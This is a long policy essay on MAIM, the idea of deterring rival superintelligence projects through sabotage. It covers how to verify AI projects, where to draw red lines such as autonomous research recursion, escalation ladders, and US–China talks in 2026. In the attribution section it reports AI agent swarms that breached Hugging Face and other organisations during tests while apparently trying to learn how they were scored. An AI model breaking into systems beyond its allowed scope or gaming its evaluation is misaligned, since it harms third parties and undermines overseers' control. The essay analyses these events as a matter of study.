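Outsiders can already see much of the AI industry's construction. In November 2025 the research group Epoch AI began publishing estimates of the power capacity of very large AI datacentres, based on satellite images, building permits and company statements. Analysts can roughly estimate how much heat the chips produce from the cooling equipment outside a building. An intelligence agency with better satellites should be able to do at least as well for big sites, though a project spread over many ordinary-looking buildings would be harder to find.

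It is much harder to see what the chips are doing. In *Proving the Negative*, an article on what arms control can teach AI policy, Daley (2026) points out that one cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To learn whether a particular training run had exceeded a limit, a monitor might need records of how the chips were connected, how heavily they were used and what they were computing. American analysts had a similar problem with China's Baotou plant, which they found but misidentified.

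Public products don't show a rival's latest progress, because companies use models internally before they release them. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it did not plan to release anything that good at mathematics for several months. A company that wanted to avoid sabotage would not announce such a result. The delay before release is also about as long as the lead that some critics of MAIM think the United States has over China.

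Even a rival that obtained the model might struggle to tell how capable it was. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In late 2025 it put Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the strongest models, at about five hours, but the margin of error ran from under two hours to over twenty because METR had too few long tasks. The estimates are even less certain for stronger models, which fail fewer of the tasks. METR can also test models openly and without hurry, unlike a foreign intelligence service working from stolen fragments.

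A government could therefore be confident that a rival had built a huge datacentre, yet be fairly unsure whether it was training a new model there and know almost nothing about what the model could do. The model's capabilities matter most to MAIM, and an insider like Penkovsky would be more useful for learning about them than another satellite.

### Checking without learning too much

Researchers are trying to design checks that would verify a narrow fact about an AI project and reveal little else. The best Cold War precedent is the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States first demanded "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised it could not accept them itself. The two sides settled on narrower ones. At one Soviet factory that also made permitted missiles, the Americans used a sensor that could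 detect whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without exposing the technical details of permitted ones.

The AI inspectors proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues would work in roughly this way, examining code and commands inside the datacentre and reporting only whether the project was complying. Unlike a human inspector, who would leave remembering any trade secrets they had seen, an AI inspector could in principle be kept on the site or erased. But both governments would have to trust the system, including that its makers had not hidden a way to pass information home and that the host could not fool it. Its task would also be harder than the factory sensor's, because it would have to recognise dangerous research that nobody had done before rather than a known type of missile.

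Scher and colleagues, who want an international halt to the development of superintelligence, think that with today's technology, monitoring requires people on site. Methods for checking chips remotely are at an early stage, and an owner could defeat some of them by refusing to update the chips' software. Their plan would monitor every group of more than 16 top-end chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025). Satellites could not find a group that small, so they would trace chips through the supply chain and use electricity records, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. They would also interview researchers, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field.

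For now, MAIM could work with less intrusive monitoring than a halt requires, because it only has to detect projects big enough to threaten a rival's survival. If better algorithms keep reducing the computation such a project needs, MAIM will eventually require monitoring that is nearly as intrusive.

Daley considers a more modest agreement, under which the United States and China would declare their largest training runs and let a joint body check the records. He expects the difficulties to make each other worse. Fear of espionage would lead a state to share less data, the missing data would leave doubts, and politicians who dislike the agreement would use those doubts to demand more access. Something similar happened in the negotiations over a comprehensive nuclear test ban. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check whether suspicious tremors were earthquakes or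 underground explosions, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

Better technology will not necessarily break this cycle. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that tools such as small satellites and AI can make arms control harder if they improve espionage along with monitoring. Daley applies this to training records, from which a rival's AI might work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing supply is. The rival could also reanalyze stored records years later with more powerful systems. Daley wants designers to measure such leaks and let the inspected state audit them. Early research has reduced leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile government.

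Daley's agreement to exchange warnings also depends on neither state expecting a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, an assumption that supporters of MAIM reject. If a lead could be decisive, the leader would have little reason to warn its rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that the leader has something to gain from inspection, because it faces sabotage unless it opens up. But that brings back the original difficulty, because the leader will fear sabotage only if it thinks its rivals can already see enough to know when to attack.

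Any inspection system must also be quick. Daley wants continuous checks during training and a fast way to challenge suspicious activity, because discovering a forbidden run after its owner has trained and copied the model gives no warning. Destroying the datacentre at that point would leave the copies intact.

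## What would count as crossing the line?

Even a state that could watch everything inside a rival's datacentres would have to decide what should make it act. Deterrence usually involves a red line, and several critics say MAIM lacks one.

Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem", after the tactic of making gains too small to provoke a fight. Suppose an American company releases a slightly better model every few months. Chinese leaders might find the tenth model intolerable, but it is only a little better than the ninth, which they tolerated. Delaney thinks the United States could also increase its stock of chips and the size of its training runs in small steps. A Chinese leader who wanted to attack would have to explain to colleagues and other governments why this model justified an attack when the last one did not.

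The explanation would be harder because most people think of training AI as a normal, legitimate business. Wildeford and Delaney point out that firing missiles at datacentres, by contrast, is far outside accepted behaviour. They argue that for MAIM to hold, governments would have to see the largest training runs, or even the construction of large datacentres, as acts of war. The lower rungs of the escalation ladder might require a smaller change in attitude, since rivals already hack each other routinely.

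In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis sets three tests for a red line. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing it, and rivals must be able to monitor it and explain it clearly. A ban on finished superintelligence would pass the first test, but anyone who waited for that line to be crossed would probably be too late.

### Recursion as the line

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM's line is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AI systems doing all the research themselves. He and Khoja think rivals would clearly be justified in disrupting such a project. They agree with their critics that a vaguer threshold, such as "AGI", would be useless.

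Drawing the line at a recursion is sensible because Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to be the most likely source of both a decisive lead and a loss of control. A state could respect that line and still use AI in its hospitals, factories and armed forces.

Abecassis objects that the line comes very late. He notes that some people think a recursion could run too quickly for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja take this to mean a recursion lasting days to weeks, but they expect one to take months or years. Nobody has seen a recursion, so both sides rely on forecasts.

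Abecassis's other worry depends less on speed. In arms control, "breakout" means turning permitted work into a weapon before anyone can intervene. A company whose AI agents already write software on their own might be able to start a recursion by doing little more than giving them a different assignment, so the permitted activity would be very close to the forbidden one.

The complaints that AI progress is too gradual and that recursion is too fast are in tension. A recursion that took a week would be a sharp break with the past, but would leave no time to respond. If it took two years, there would be plenty of time, but people's share of the research might shrink month by month without an obvious moment to object. The reply that recursion will be slow therefore answers Abecassis but makes the line less clear. Delaney expects rivals to have time to notice, but still calls recursion "quite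 fuzzy and continuous" as a threshold.

States could draw the line earlier, and Hendrycks and Khoja think inspections would let them enforce such limits with wider safety margins. Abecassis doubts that a limit on dangerous abilities would work, because AI tends to improve at many things together. A model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too. Developers also cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can add to its abilities after testing it. He prefers limits on the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, which outsiders can monitor more easily. But these limits would prevent advanced AI from being developed at all, which he accepts would delay some of its benefits.

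An unsigned comment defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's essay brings out a further complication. The danger to a state depends on the gap between its AI and its rival's, not on the rival's absolute level. The same recursion could be tolerable to a country about to start its own and terrifying to one a year behind. The line would then depend partly on the threatening state's own progress, which it may want to keep secret. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge some of the difficulty when they list defining thresholds among the "wicked problems" of AI policy, which are open-ended and have no final solution.

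### Clear and unclear nuclear lines

Wildeford and Delaney contrast all this with the use of a nuclear weapon, which is unmistakable. They say that for countries other than the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the line is building a weapon, and that this too is "quite clear and visible". They are right about use, but the history of nuclear programmes makes their claim about building doubtful.

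Thomas Schelling explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the line against nuclear use was so strong because "none" is a limit that both sides can recognise without discussing it, and each knows that the other recognises it. If some use were allowed, the two sides would have to agree on how many weapons, how large and against what. Schelling thought rivers and coastlines made good limits in war for the same reason. The line has little to do with the size of the explosion, since a small nuclear weapon can do less damage than a large raid with ordinary bombs.

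He illustrated the alternative with a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades about. No single movement is worth punishing, and the parent ends up calling out not to swim too far.

A first nuclear test is almost as conspicuous as nuclear use, since instruments around the world can detect the shock. But the test usually comes after the country has a bomb, and a country can build bombs without testing them. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing the design first, and South Africa built six bombs without a full test. In October 2006 Christopher Hill, the American negotiator on North Korea, said that the United States would not live with a nuclear North Korea. North Korea tested a bomb five days later. President Bush responded with sanctions and drew a new line, warning North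 Korea not to pass nuclear weapons to other states or terrorists. The test had clearly crossed the first line, but enforcing that line would have meant risking a war in Korea.

For uranium enrichment, states have had to choose where on a scale to draw the line. The table shows how much of the work of enriching natural uranium to weapons grade is complete at each level. The shares are calculated from the standard formula for enrichment work, assuming that uranium-235 makes up 0.3 per cent of the discarded uranium.

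| Level of enrichment | Share of the work already done | How it has served as a line in Iran's case |
|---|---|---|
| None (natural uranium, 0.7%) | 0% | American demand in 2025 |
| 3.67% | About 60% | Limit in the 2015 nuclear agreement |
| 20% | About 90% | Israel's line in 2012, for a stock big enough for one bomb |
| 60% | About 98% | Iran's highest declared level, from April 2021 |
| 90% | 100% | Usual level for weapons |

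In September 2012 Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, held up a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it. He wanted to stop Iran before it had enough uranium enriched to 20 per cent to make a bomb with further enrichment, an amount analysts put at about 240 kilograms. Iran continued enriching, but it converted some of the uranium to another form and kept the rest below that amount. A numerical limit can apparently restrain a government, at least when the threat is public and inspectors report the size of the stockpile every few months.

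The restraint ended in April 2021, when Iran began enriching to 60 per cent after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. Israel and the United States did not bomb the enrichment plants for another four years. In April 2025 Steve Witkoff, the American envoy, spoke of holding Iran to 3.67 per cent, then said a day later that it must end enrichment altogether. Zero is the kind of limit Schelling favoured, but Iran refused it, claiming a right to enrich for peaceful purposes. A conspicuous line is easier to recognise, but it may require more than the other side will give up.

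The word "fully" in the definition of recursion is meant to set a similar limit, at the point where no people are left in the research. But if the word is read literally, a company could stay within the limit by having one scientist approve the AI's plans each morning. If "nearly fully autonomous" also counts, the argument about slices begins again. The percentage of research that is automated might also be misleading. Uranium enriched to 20 per cent sounds far from a bomb, but most of the enrichment work is already done, and physicists can calculate how much remains. Nobody has a formula for how much harder it is to automate the last tenth of AI research than the first.

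### Can a vague threat deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja's second answer is that deterrence does not need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. Laws that use undefined words such as "reasonable" also restrain people. Delaney notes that nobody in Europe has specified exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before NATO shot it down. He thinks Russia would be bolder if it knew that NATO would never shoot.

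These examples show that a vague threat can prevent extreme acts, but they give less reason to think it can prevent small steps. In February 2024 American security agencies said that hackers working for the Chinese government had broken into the networks of energy, water and transport companies, apparently so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. In September 2025 three Russian fighter jets spent about twelve minutes in Estonian airspace. Neither country committed an extreme act, but both went further than their opponents wanted. MAIM would have to prevent small steps too, because its purpose is to stop a builder on the way to superintelligence. The legal comparison is weaker still, because it relies on a court to settle what was reasonable, and no court could do that for an AI project.

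How well a vague line works also depends on the penalty. As an illustration, suppose that a builder can advance in small steps, each worth 1 to it. It knows that its rival will attack at one of the next 40 steps, but not which, and thinks each equally likely. If an attack would cost the builder 20, the expected cost of the first step is:

20 ÷ 40 = **0.5**

The first step is worth taking. Each safe step leaves fewer places where the line could be, so the next is riskier. After 20 safe steps, the expected loss from another is 20 ÷ 20 = 1, which equals the gain, so the builder stops. The builder had a 50 per cent chance of being attacked before getting that far. If an attack would cause a loss of 100, even the first step has an expected loss of 2.5, and the builder never starts.

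With a severe penalty, a vague line can deter better than a precise one at step 40, because with the precise line the builder would know that the first 39 steps were safe. With a mild penalty, a vague line can lead to an attack that a precise one would have prevented. The threat in the cyber example is nuclear retaliation, whereas most of the MAIM ladder consists of sabotage that might destroy some chips and set the builder back a few months. Threats of sabotage probably need clearer lines than nuclear threats do.

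Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to keep discussing how they would respond to particular developments, so that the line doesn't stay vague for long, and to revise it as AI changes. If talks fail, the builder could still learn from early, limited sabotage that it had gone too far. Delaney likewise expects China to begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before anything worse. That is plausible if the builder connects the sabotage with the right activity. A company that loses a training run in the same week that it starts a recursion, buys a new cluster of chips and signs a military contract would have to guess which of the three prompted the sabotage.

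### The line in 2026

In 2026 the leading American companies began to publish the sort of evidence a rival would need. In September Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that as of August Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

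The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's staff still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have a more independent system, an automated AI researcher, by March 2028.

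Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Cunningham and co-authors found that the feedback loops in which better AI speeds up AI research are not yet self-sustaining. Both could be right, since a loop can speed up research for some time before it becomes self-sustaining.

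Nobody had announced crossing the line as Hendrycks and colleagues define it. An AI that leads a quarter of the work under supervision is not doing fully autonomous research, and neither is an AI intern. But Chinese analysts could disagree about the definition as much as about the intelligence they had gathered. One who wanted to argue that a recursion had begun could quote Anthropic's chief executive, while one who wanted to calm things down could quote OpenAI's definition.

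The figures also don't show when the line will be crossed. If Anthropic's index keeps rising by about 25 percentage points every six months, it will pass 90 per cent towards the end of 2027. But new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and then quickly. If the odds that Claude leads a given piece of work keep growing as fast as they did between February and August, taking February's figure as 1 per cent, the index will reach about 92 per cent by February 2027. Two data points are too few to show which forecast is better. Even an index of 100 per cent would not establish that the line had been crossed, because Claude could "lead" work under supervision while people still made the most important decisions.

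Cunningham and co-authors' test is closer to what rivals have reason to fear, since a self-sustaining loop could put one state far ahead. But it would be hard to use as a red line, because researchers might need months of data to establish that a loop had become self-sustaining, and much of that data would belong to the company under suspicion. Anthropic and OpenAI published their figures voluntarily, and they would have an obvious reason to stop publishing them if a rising index could provoke sabotage.

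Chinese companies are also open about this ambition. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Companies would be unlikely to publicize such plans if they considered them an act of war, so Wildeford and Delaney's point about legitimacy still holds for the activity that Hendrycks and Khoja want to forbid.

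### What governments have said

No government is on public record as saying it would sabotage a rival's AI project if research there became fully autonomous. The United States and China have started talking about AI, but mostly about accidents and military use.

In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that it said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name overstates the agenda, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" loosely. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry described a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, and said that it "respects the US side's wording".

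On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Hendrycks and Khoja hope for talks with a similar purpose, but theirs would cover how each side would respond if the other went too far.

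Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but he gave no details of what these would be or when negotiations would take place (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Bessent said in an interview that the leaders had also agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). No written statement from the summit included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

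The military understanding at least resembles one of Schelling's limits, because it rules out any major attack without a human decision. The two countries had taken a narrower step in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A parallel rule for research might forbid any AI system from designing its successor without human approval. It would be easy to state but would have the same weakness as the word "fully", since a person can approve a design without understanding it.

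Attitudes in Beijing may be shifting. A few days before the summit, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that has goals in conflict with human expectations and threatens human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. Hendrycks and Khoja predicted this kind of change in norms. But the article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. It was also about loss of control, a risk that gives China as much reason to worry about its own companies as about American ones.

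The first threshold the two governments agree on will probably be for reporting accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and the governments would then have to decide which ones to tell each other about. He suggested starting with AI agents that break into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Such incidents are visible and have victims, so they are much easier to define than a gradual change in who does the research at Anthropic or Zhipu.

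## Would sabotage stay limited or lead to war?

Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to clarify the escalation ladder before either sabotages a large training run, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a larger war. They hope any conflict would then go no further than disabling AI projects.

### Kahn's forty-four rungs

Herman Kahn, a physicist who became a nuclear strategist at RAND, popularised the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and colleagues cite him only for the phrase "thinking about the unthinkable". In *On Escalation* (1965), Kahn listed 44 rungs, from an "ostensible crisis" to "spasm or insensate war", in which leaders simply fire everything they have. He wanted to show that leaders would still have choices after a war began, even a nuclear one. He divided the ladder with six thresholds and expected the character of a conflict to change at each.

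| Kahn's threshold | Between rungs | First step beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Don't rock the boat | 3 and 4 | Both sides harden their positions |
| Nuclear war is unthinkable | 9 and 10 | A provocative break in diplomatic relations |
| No nuclear use | 20 and 21 | A local nuclear war, fought as an example |
| Central sanctuary | 25 and 26 | A demonstration attack on the enemy's homeland |
| Central war | 31 and 32 | A formal declaration of general war |
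| City targeting | 38 and 39 | A slow exchange of attacks on cities |

A missile strike on a datacentre in Texas or Inner Mongolia would violate the "central sanctuary", Kahn's name for the great powers' own territory. He ranked such a violation above a local nuclear war elsewhere on his escalation ladder. He had nuclear attacks in mind, so the comparison is loose, but the Cold War supports his view that homelands were special. American and Soviet pilots shot at each other over Korea, yet neither country bombed the other. The MAIM ladder reaches physical attacks on the homeland by its fourth rung, because the datacentres are there.

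The victim could also mistake a conventional strike for a nuclear one. The US Defense Department wrote in 2023 that China may be exploring conventionally armed missiles of intercontinental range. If China fired one at a datacentre in Texas, American radar operators could not tell whether its warhead was nuclear.

Kahn used the term "escalation dominance" for one side's advantage at a particular level of conflict. The side without that advantage has a reason to move the conflict to another level. Under MAIM, the victim is usually ahead in AI, so the attacker has no project of equal value to lose. If China ruined an American intelligence recursion, the United States could disable a Chinese datacentre in return, but it would still have lost more. A president who wanted to inflict an equal loss might attack Chinese satellites or warships, which would extend the conflict beyond AI.

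### Would both sides see the same rungs?

Kahn subtitled his book "Metaphors and Scenarios" and did not claim that opponents would climb the escalation ladder in order. Soviet military writers publicly dismissed the idea of a limited nuclear war. The United States tried a similar step-by-step method in Vietnam. From March 1965 it gradually increased its bombing, pausing several times to invite talks. The North Vietnamese were meant to see what was coming and give way, but they built up their air defences and kept sending troops south. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that a builder would learn from early, limited sabotage, but this depends on the builder reading such signals better than Hanoi did.

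Clear warnings can fail too. In October 1950 Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed into North Korea. Officials in Washington thought he was bluffing, and within weeks Chinese and American soldiers were fighting.

The lower rungs are especially hard to tell apart. An intruder in the software that runs a datacentre's cooling system needs much the same access to study it as to prepare to break it, so a victim who finds the intruder cannot know whether this is the first rung or the third. Hendrycks and colleagues also put attacks on datacentres and attacks on the power plants that supply them on the same rung, although Hendrycks himself expects far more anger if the plant also serves a city.

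The proposal also calls for each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. This is hard to reconcile with its recommendation of cyberattacks that leave "few overt signs of intrusion", and its point that training runs are unpredictable enough to provide cover. A government could announce a general policy of sabotage and deny each operation, but the victim would then have to guess how far the conflict had escalated. The government would also find it hard to prove that its threat was real, because a missile still works after it is shown in a parade, but a company that learns of a flaw in its software will fix it.

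### A threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling pictured escalation differently. He asked how a state could use the danger of nuclear war when no sane leader would start one on purpose over a limited dispute. His answer, in *The Strategy of Conflict*, was a "threat that leaves something to chance". A leader can deliberately begin something that might get out of hand, such as a naval blockade, and the opponent must then decide whether to keep sharing the risk. Schelling compared the brink of war to a slope that gets steeper, where either side may slip into war without intending to.

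Sabotage fits this description well. China could not convincingly threaten nuclear war over an American training run, but it could begin a campaign that carries a small risk of one. That risk may do much of the deterring. In the earlier illustration of a race for a prize worth 100, sabotage that cost the builder a further 10 would deter it only if the chance of success exceeded 91 per cent. Suppose that successful sabotage also brings a 2 per cent chance of a war costing 10,000. The expected extra loss rises by 200, to 210, and the threshold becomes:

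100 ÷ (100 + 210) = **32%**

An escalation ladder that removed all risk of sabotage leading to war would also make sabotage a much weaker deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues want a frightening threat and a containable conflict, but pursuing either goal partly undermines the other.

The saboteur faces the same risk. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration said it would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples included attacks on civilian infrastructure and on nuclear command and warning systems. The Biden administration dropped the examples in its 2022 review but still sought to deter "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". Russia's November 2024 doctrine allows a nuclear response to some conventional attacks. China says it will never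 use nuclear weapons first.

Very few people would believe an American threat to use nuclear weapons over ruined chips. An attack on the power grid around a datacentre is closer to what the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said might warrant a nuclear response, and a strike on chips that also serve the nuclear forces would be closer still. The United States also has many non-nuclear ways to retaliate. A saboteur therefore has to weigh the danger of acting against the danger of leaving the AI project alone.

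As an illustration, suppose that a war would cost a Chinese leader 1,000, that American superintelligence would cost 500, and that sabotage has a 60 per cent chance of preventing it. If the leader is certain that superintelligence is coming, sabotage is worth it at any risk of war below:

0.6 × 500 ÷ 1,000 = **30%**

If he thinks the forecast has only a 10 per cent chance of being right, the figure falls to 3 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on what leaders believe about AI.

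### Acting before it is too late

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash for RAND, provides a framework for those beliefs. Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 430* that the work found preventive attack more likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and more likely still if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first. Uncertainty could make leaders more anxious to act or more reluctant to gamble on a danger they cannot measure.

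This led Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, to ask whether to tell policymakers how powerful AI might become if that knowledge makes war more likely. The question is especially relevant to MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM needs no lengthy treaty negotiations, only that states "collectively recognize their strategic situation". But recognizing it would mean holding beliefs very close to those that make an attack most likely. Spreading the theory could therefore increase the danger before it produces any restraint. Ignorance is not safer, though, because a government that discovered the danger late, and alone, might panic.

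Mazarr doubts that either government currently thinks this way. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most accounts suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr accepts that a single, obvious threshold could change this. He and his RAND colleagues feared that each side would then watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia", which could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

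Two states with exposed, nearly finished AI projects would each have a reason to strike first, as states with exposed bomber forces once did. A state building AI may also want to attack a saboteur's weapons before the saboteur can use them. A cyberattack on computers in a hackers' office might pass without much notice, but a raid on missiles to protect a datacentre could look like the start of a general war.

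Cyberweapons add another pressure to act early, because secret access does not last. Suppose a state has broken into a rival's datacentre, and that each month there is a 20 per cent chance that the owner notices or installs an update that shuts the intruder out. The chance of still having access after six months is 0.8^6, or about 26 per cent. The state would therefore be tempted to use its access before it had strong evidence that the rival's project was dangerous. A submarine crew with nuclear missiles, by contrast, loses very little by waiting a year.

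RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a game-theoretic model in which two rivals choose whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. As they come to believe that AGI is near, less time remains to punish cheating, so the fear of detection loses its force. Only measures linked to what happens after AGI arrives may still deter them. A frightened government may also think it lacks the months needed to climb an escalation ladder one rung at a time, and so might start near the top.

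### Blaming the wrong culprit

A victim of covert sabotage might blame its own engineers. The conflict would then go no further, but the sabotage would not deter anyone. Blaming the wrong country would be more dangerous. With only two leading AI powers, each would be the other's obvious suspect, and Russia or another third party could exploit that. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep AI chips away from rogue regimes so that responsible states make the decisions, but a government with few chips could still wreck another country's project if it had good hackers.

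In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Some officials suspected Iraq, but the culprits were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them. Twenty years later, hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, using code with false clues that pointed to North Korea. American prosecutors eventually charged Russian military intelligence officers. Investigators identified the right culprits in both cases, and in 1998 they did so before anyone acted on the suspicion of Iraq.

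Since then, AI agents have become another possible culprit. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, attackers broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found that a swarm of its agents had probably carried it out during a test. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had also breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

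If agents like these had broken into a Chinese AI company, Chinese officials would have had good reason to suspect the American government, and might not have believed a truthful denial. A state that had ordered an attack could also claim that an agent had escaped. The Hugging Face case became clear within about nine days because the company responsible investigated its own agents and published what it found, which a rival government could not count on.

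RAND has simulated this kind of confusion in games where players act as senior American officials. Its Robot Insurgency exercise, which it ran four times, opens with a massive cyberattack that the government struggles to attribute. In a series of seven games described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, China stirred up American anger about AI and then physically attacked AI infrastructure. The players could not tell protest, foreign influence and sabotage apart in time to decide on a response. They had two hours. A real government would have longer, but it would also want much better proof before retaliating against China.

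### Would a race be safer?

Hendrycks and Khoja reply, as they do to concerns about poor visibility, that the danger comes from the race itself and that agreed thresholds, talks and inspection would reduce it. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest joint off-switches, which would let several states stop a project together so that none had to attack it alone. In their scenario, an American superintelligence project can lead to escalation even if nobody sabotages it and it fails, because China would still see it as a bid for domination.

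Several writers less committed to MAIM agree that racing is dangerous. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the beliefs that make a race attractive also make it reckless. If superintelligence would give one state complete dominance, its rivals have a strong reason to fight before it arrives. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, Katzke and Futerman used game theory to conclude that such a race would threaten international stability even more than the nuclear race did.

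*Against racing to AGI* includes preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing, which it defines as risks of at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. It judges that cooperation, and perhaps "carefully crafted deterrence measures", would carry much smaller risks. This judgment supports MAIM less than it appears to, because the preventive attack it counts as a risk of racing is the same act that MAIM threatens. Deterrence is safer only if the threat stops the race without being carried out.

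The paper sets out the racers' reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. The numbers are only there to rank the outcomes:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **You race** | 4 | 2 |

Racing is better in both columns. But if racing alone would probably cause a war, its value might be 2 instead of 4. Holding back is then better if the rival also holds back, though racing is still better if the rival races. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice only if the chance that the rival will race is below one third. Katzke and Futerman call this kind of situation a trust dilemma.

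MAIM is also supposed to raise the 0, the payoff for holding back while the rival races, because a state that holds back can sabotage its rival and so need not lose everything. If sabotage raises the 0 to 2.5, holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does, and a state no longer has to trust its rival. If sabotage often leads to war, the 0 may rise only to 1, and a state that expects its rival to race would still race too. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much a state can save by sabotage, given the risk of war.

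RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a similar point but reaches a more pessimistic result. In its basic model, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but they sabotage each other instead. Allowing preemptive strikes makes the situation less stable. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's prediction that sabotage will come by default, but undermines the hope that it will settle into a calm stand-off. As with any such model, the result depends on the payoffs its author chose.

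To show that MAIM's rules reduce the risk of war, its supporters would need evidence on how many attacks there would be and how likely each is to start a war. In this invented comparison, each attack carries an independent risk:

| Situation | Attacks | Chance that each leads to war | Chance of war overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A race with no agreed rules | 4 | 5% | 19% |
| Agreed rules, and the threat usually deters | 2 | 2% | 4% |
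| Agreed rules, and sabotage becomes routine | 20 | 2% | 33% |

In both of the last two rows, the rules make each attack safer. Critics have to show that this would lead states to attack much more often. They can cite the stability–instability paradox, the idea that two states confident of avoiding nuclear war may feel freer to fight on a smaller scale. India and Pakistan, for example, fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Supporters have to show that the attacks would have happened anyway, or that a few early ones would bring the builder to negotiate.

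States have hacked each other for decades without going to war over it, which is reassuring up to a point. But *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) finds that known cyber operations have largely fallen short of what strategists expected and have mostly had only tactical uses. Victims may have shown restraint because they had lost so little. Sabotage that stopped a superintelligence project would be a strategic success of a kind missing from this record.

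### Evidence from war games

War games offer some evidence about how people behave under this pressure, though players know that nobody will die. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider studied games held at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016, and found that officials were very reluctant to answer cyberattacks with military force. This supports the view that sabotage in the lower half of MAIM's escalation ladder would stay limited.

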